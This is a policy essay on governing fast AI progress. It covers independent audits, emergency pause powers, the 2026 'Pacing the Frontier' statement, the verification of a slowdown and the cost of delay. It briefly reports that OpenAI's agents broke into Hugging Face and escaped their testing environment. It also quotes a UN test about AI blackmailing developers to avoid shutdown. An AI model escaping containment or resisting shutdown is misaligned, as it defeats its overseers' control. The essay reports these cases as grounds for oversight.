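In February, Ball opposed detailed safety standards for developers because he doubted that officials could design good ones. He preferred to have independent private bodies check whether companies keep their own safety promises. His model is financial auditing. If the law required Walmart to publish its income but nobody audited the figure, investors would have little reason to trust it. By his rough estimate, audits are fairly cheap, costing a public company less than 0.1% of its revenue on average.

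AI companies now operate much as Walmart would if no one audited it. In February, within a day of OpenAI releasing a new model, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's SB 53. Parts of OpenAI's safety policy were ambiguous, and no trusted body could settle what the policy required.

But auditing sometimes fails badly. The auditor of the energy company Enron approved misleading accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. Ball lists several ways his own proposal could go wrong, including auditors who become too friendly with the industry, checks that turn into box-ticking, and costs that keep out new companies. The risk of auditors becoming too friendly is greatest when a company pays its own inspector, as American steamboat owners did before 1852.

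One of Ball's answers is insurance. An insurer could agree to cover some of a developer's legal liability only if the developer passed an independent check, and the insurer would lose money if the check was too lenient. This is better than letting developers choose their auditors, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so the incentive is weakest for the worst risks. Ball discloses a small financial stake in an AI insurance start-up.

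### Misusing the new powers

The usual objection to emergency powers is that governments keep them for other purposes. Officials gave no public reasons for the June order when they sent it. With a permanent power to pause AI research, they could punish a critic or help a friend, again without giving public reasons. If they slowed every company except one, that company would gain a lead, and even a few months might be decisive during an intelligence explosion. The company would therefore have a strong reason to give the government something in return, such as early access to its best models.

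Careful drafting can reduce this danger. A law could apply the same measurable threshold to every developer, so that officials couldn't simply choose a target. It could also require officials to publish their legal grounds at once, and end any pause after 30 days unless a court or legislature renewed it. These rules would not delay the first response, because review would come afterwards. Chan and colleagues also recommend requiring the government's own AI systems to obey the law, publishing how those systems should behave, and giving citizens access to AI that can help them detect abuses.

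Such safeguards won't help much in a country where nobody can enforce the law against its rulers, who could use a power to pause AI research as they liked. Reporting requirements are less dangerous, because officials can do less harm by knowing about research than by deciding who may do it. It therefore makes sense to introduce reporting first and to settle the limits on stronger powers before a government needs to use those powers on a particular company.

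### The call to pace the frontier

Even a well-prepared government might not keep up if AI improved too quickly. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement.

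The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Many were alarmed because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites one count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the statement, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google's AI division. It also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Ball signed it too. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed as badly about the safety of a bridge,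 the bridge would close immediately.

In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that he wanted "cast iron guarantees" around the safety of AI (Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026)). He also asked for international red lines (Stanciuc (2026), *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). AFP's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) quotes one of his tests, that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. OpenAI's agents had already escaped their testing environment in July, and Türk has no power to make a company pull back.

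A week later he wrote to governments and AI developers, complaining that the world relied almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices. By then Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, with public support from Altman and from Elon Musk of xAI (AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026)).

Some people doubt that the companies are sincere about a pause. Outlook Business quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who argued that Anthropic did not really want one and was trying to impress investors before going public. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused the company of warning about disaster while racing ahead. Governments could test the executives' sincerity by offering them an agreement with strict inspections.

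### What a pause would need

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. To meet its conditions, an agreement would have to bind leading companies in several countries and specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the computers involved have many other uses.

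The temptation to cheat can be described as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, but both would do better if they both slowed down than if they both raced.

Now suppose that inspectors detect secret racing with probability q, after which both companies race and get 1 each. A company that cheats can expect

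4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q.

This is less than 3, the payoff for keeping the agreement, if q is more than one third. But a secret lead in recursive self-improvement might be worth much more than 4. If it were worth 20, cheating would bring 20 − 19q, and inspectors would have to catch cheats more than 89% of the time. The more a company expects to gain from an intelligence explosion, the better verification has to be.

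A company could pause on its own, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front. If a developer with a four-month lead stopped for six months while its rivals kept going at the same speed, it would end up two months behind, and the new leader might be less careful.

An agreement among companies could also break competition law, which normally stops rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, mentioned this problem. The same problem could affect the "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that state legislators proposed to the companies in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). A government could help by deciding in advance which agreements it would allow.

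Slowing down might not mean doing less research overall. Fist and Khan would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encourage companies to move people and computers from that research to safety work or useful applications. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, another post on Mowshowitz's blog, lists many uses for the extra time, including developing better ways to see what happens inside a model and giving independent auditors plenty of practice. Redirecting resources this way would reduce the losses from a slowdown, but inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from work that mainly makes AI more capable, and the same experiment can do both.

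MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that speeding up AI now could make an intelligence explosion gentler. If researchers found more of the available software improvements beforehand, fewer would remain when AI took over the research, so progress at its peak might be slower. That could help if governments used the earlier warning well. But speeding up would also bring forward the date by which governments had to be ready, which is a serious drawback if they are already behind.

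### What delay costs

A pause could lead to deaths by delaying medical progress. Nick Bostrom, who once compared us to children with a bomb, takes this risk seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive now and compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive now will eventually die.

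People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the health of a 20-year-old, Bostrom reckons, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would then give people a longer expected life than never building it if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any p below about 97%.

That is a startling result, but it is about building superintelligence or never building it, and a pause is a much smaller step. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% now. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so after a year's delay 99.25% of the people alive today would still be there to benefit. On the same way of counting, the delay is worthwhile if

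0.9925 × (1 − new risk) > 0.80,

which means that it has to reduce the risk to about 19.4%. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it to about 14%. A well-used year could plausibly remove more than half a percentage point of risk, while a pause during which nobody learned anything would only cost lives.

The figure of 1,400 years is a guess, and if AI extended life much less, people would lose less by waiting. Counting future generations would justify longer delays, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions we should develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. But pausing at that late stage means stopping when progress may be fastest and the temptation to continue strongest, so his plan needs the kind of tools that the July signatories want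 governments to build.

### From reporting rules to not building at all

The preparedness argument supports different conclusions depending on how badly institutions fall short.

| How badly institutions fall short | What the argument supports |
|---|---|
| They could cope, but can't see what is happening inside AI companies | Reporting, independent checks and expert staff, without limits on development |
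| They could cope if powers and plans were ready in advance | Agreed triggers and emergency powers with safeguards |
| Even well-prepared institutions could not keep up at full speed | A verified slowdown with clear terms for ending it |
| No institutions we could build would be good enough, however long they had | Not building self-improving AI at all |

Each row needs stronger evidence than the one before, because the measures become more expensive and harder to reverse. Someone can accept the first row while doubting that an intelligence explosion will ever happen, since governments would learn from the reports either way. The last row depends on a claim about every institution people might ever create, which no study of today's governments could establish.

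Soares thinks society will need to deal with the danger of self-improving AI "by just not going there". This is in tension with deep pessimism about institutions, because a permanent ban would require governments to cooperate for as long as anyone could build the technology. But a ban would require less of inspectors in one respect, because they would only have to find forbidden research, not judge whether a new model was safe.

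But finding it would get harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400, which could fit in an ordinary warehouse. A ban on AI research would slow this trend, but to stop it, governments would have to control research as well as chips, and research ideas are easy to hide.

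The alternative is a strict kind of pause that forbids self-improving AI until its developers have met agreed conditions, such as showing that they can control it. This avoids claiming that no future institution could be good enough to manage the technology. But somebody would still have to judge whether the conditions had been met, under pressure to say yes from companies and governments with a great deal to gain.
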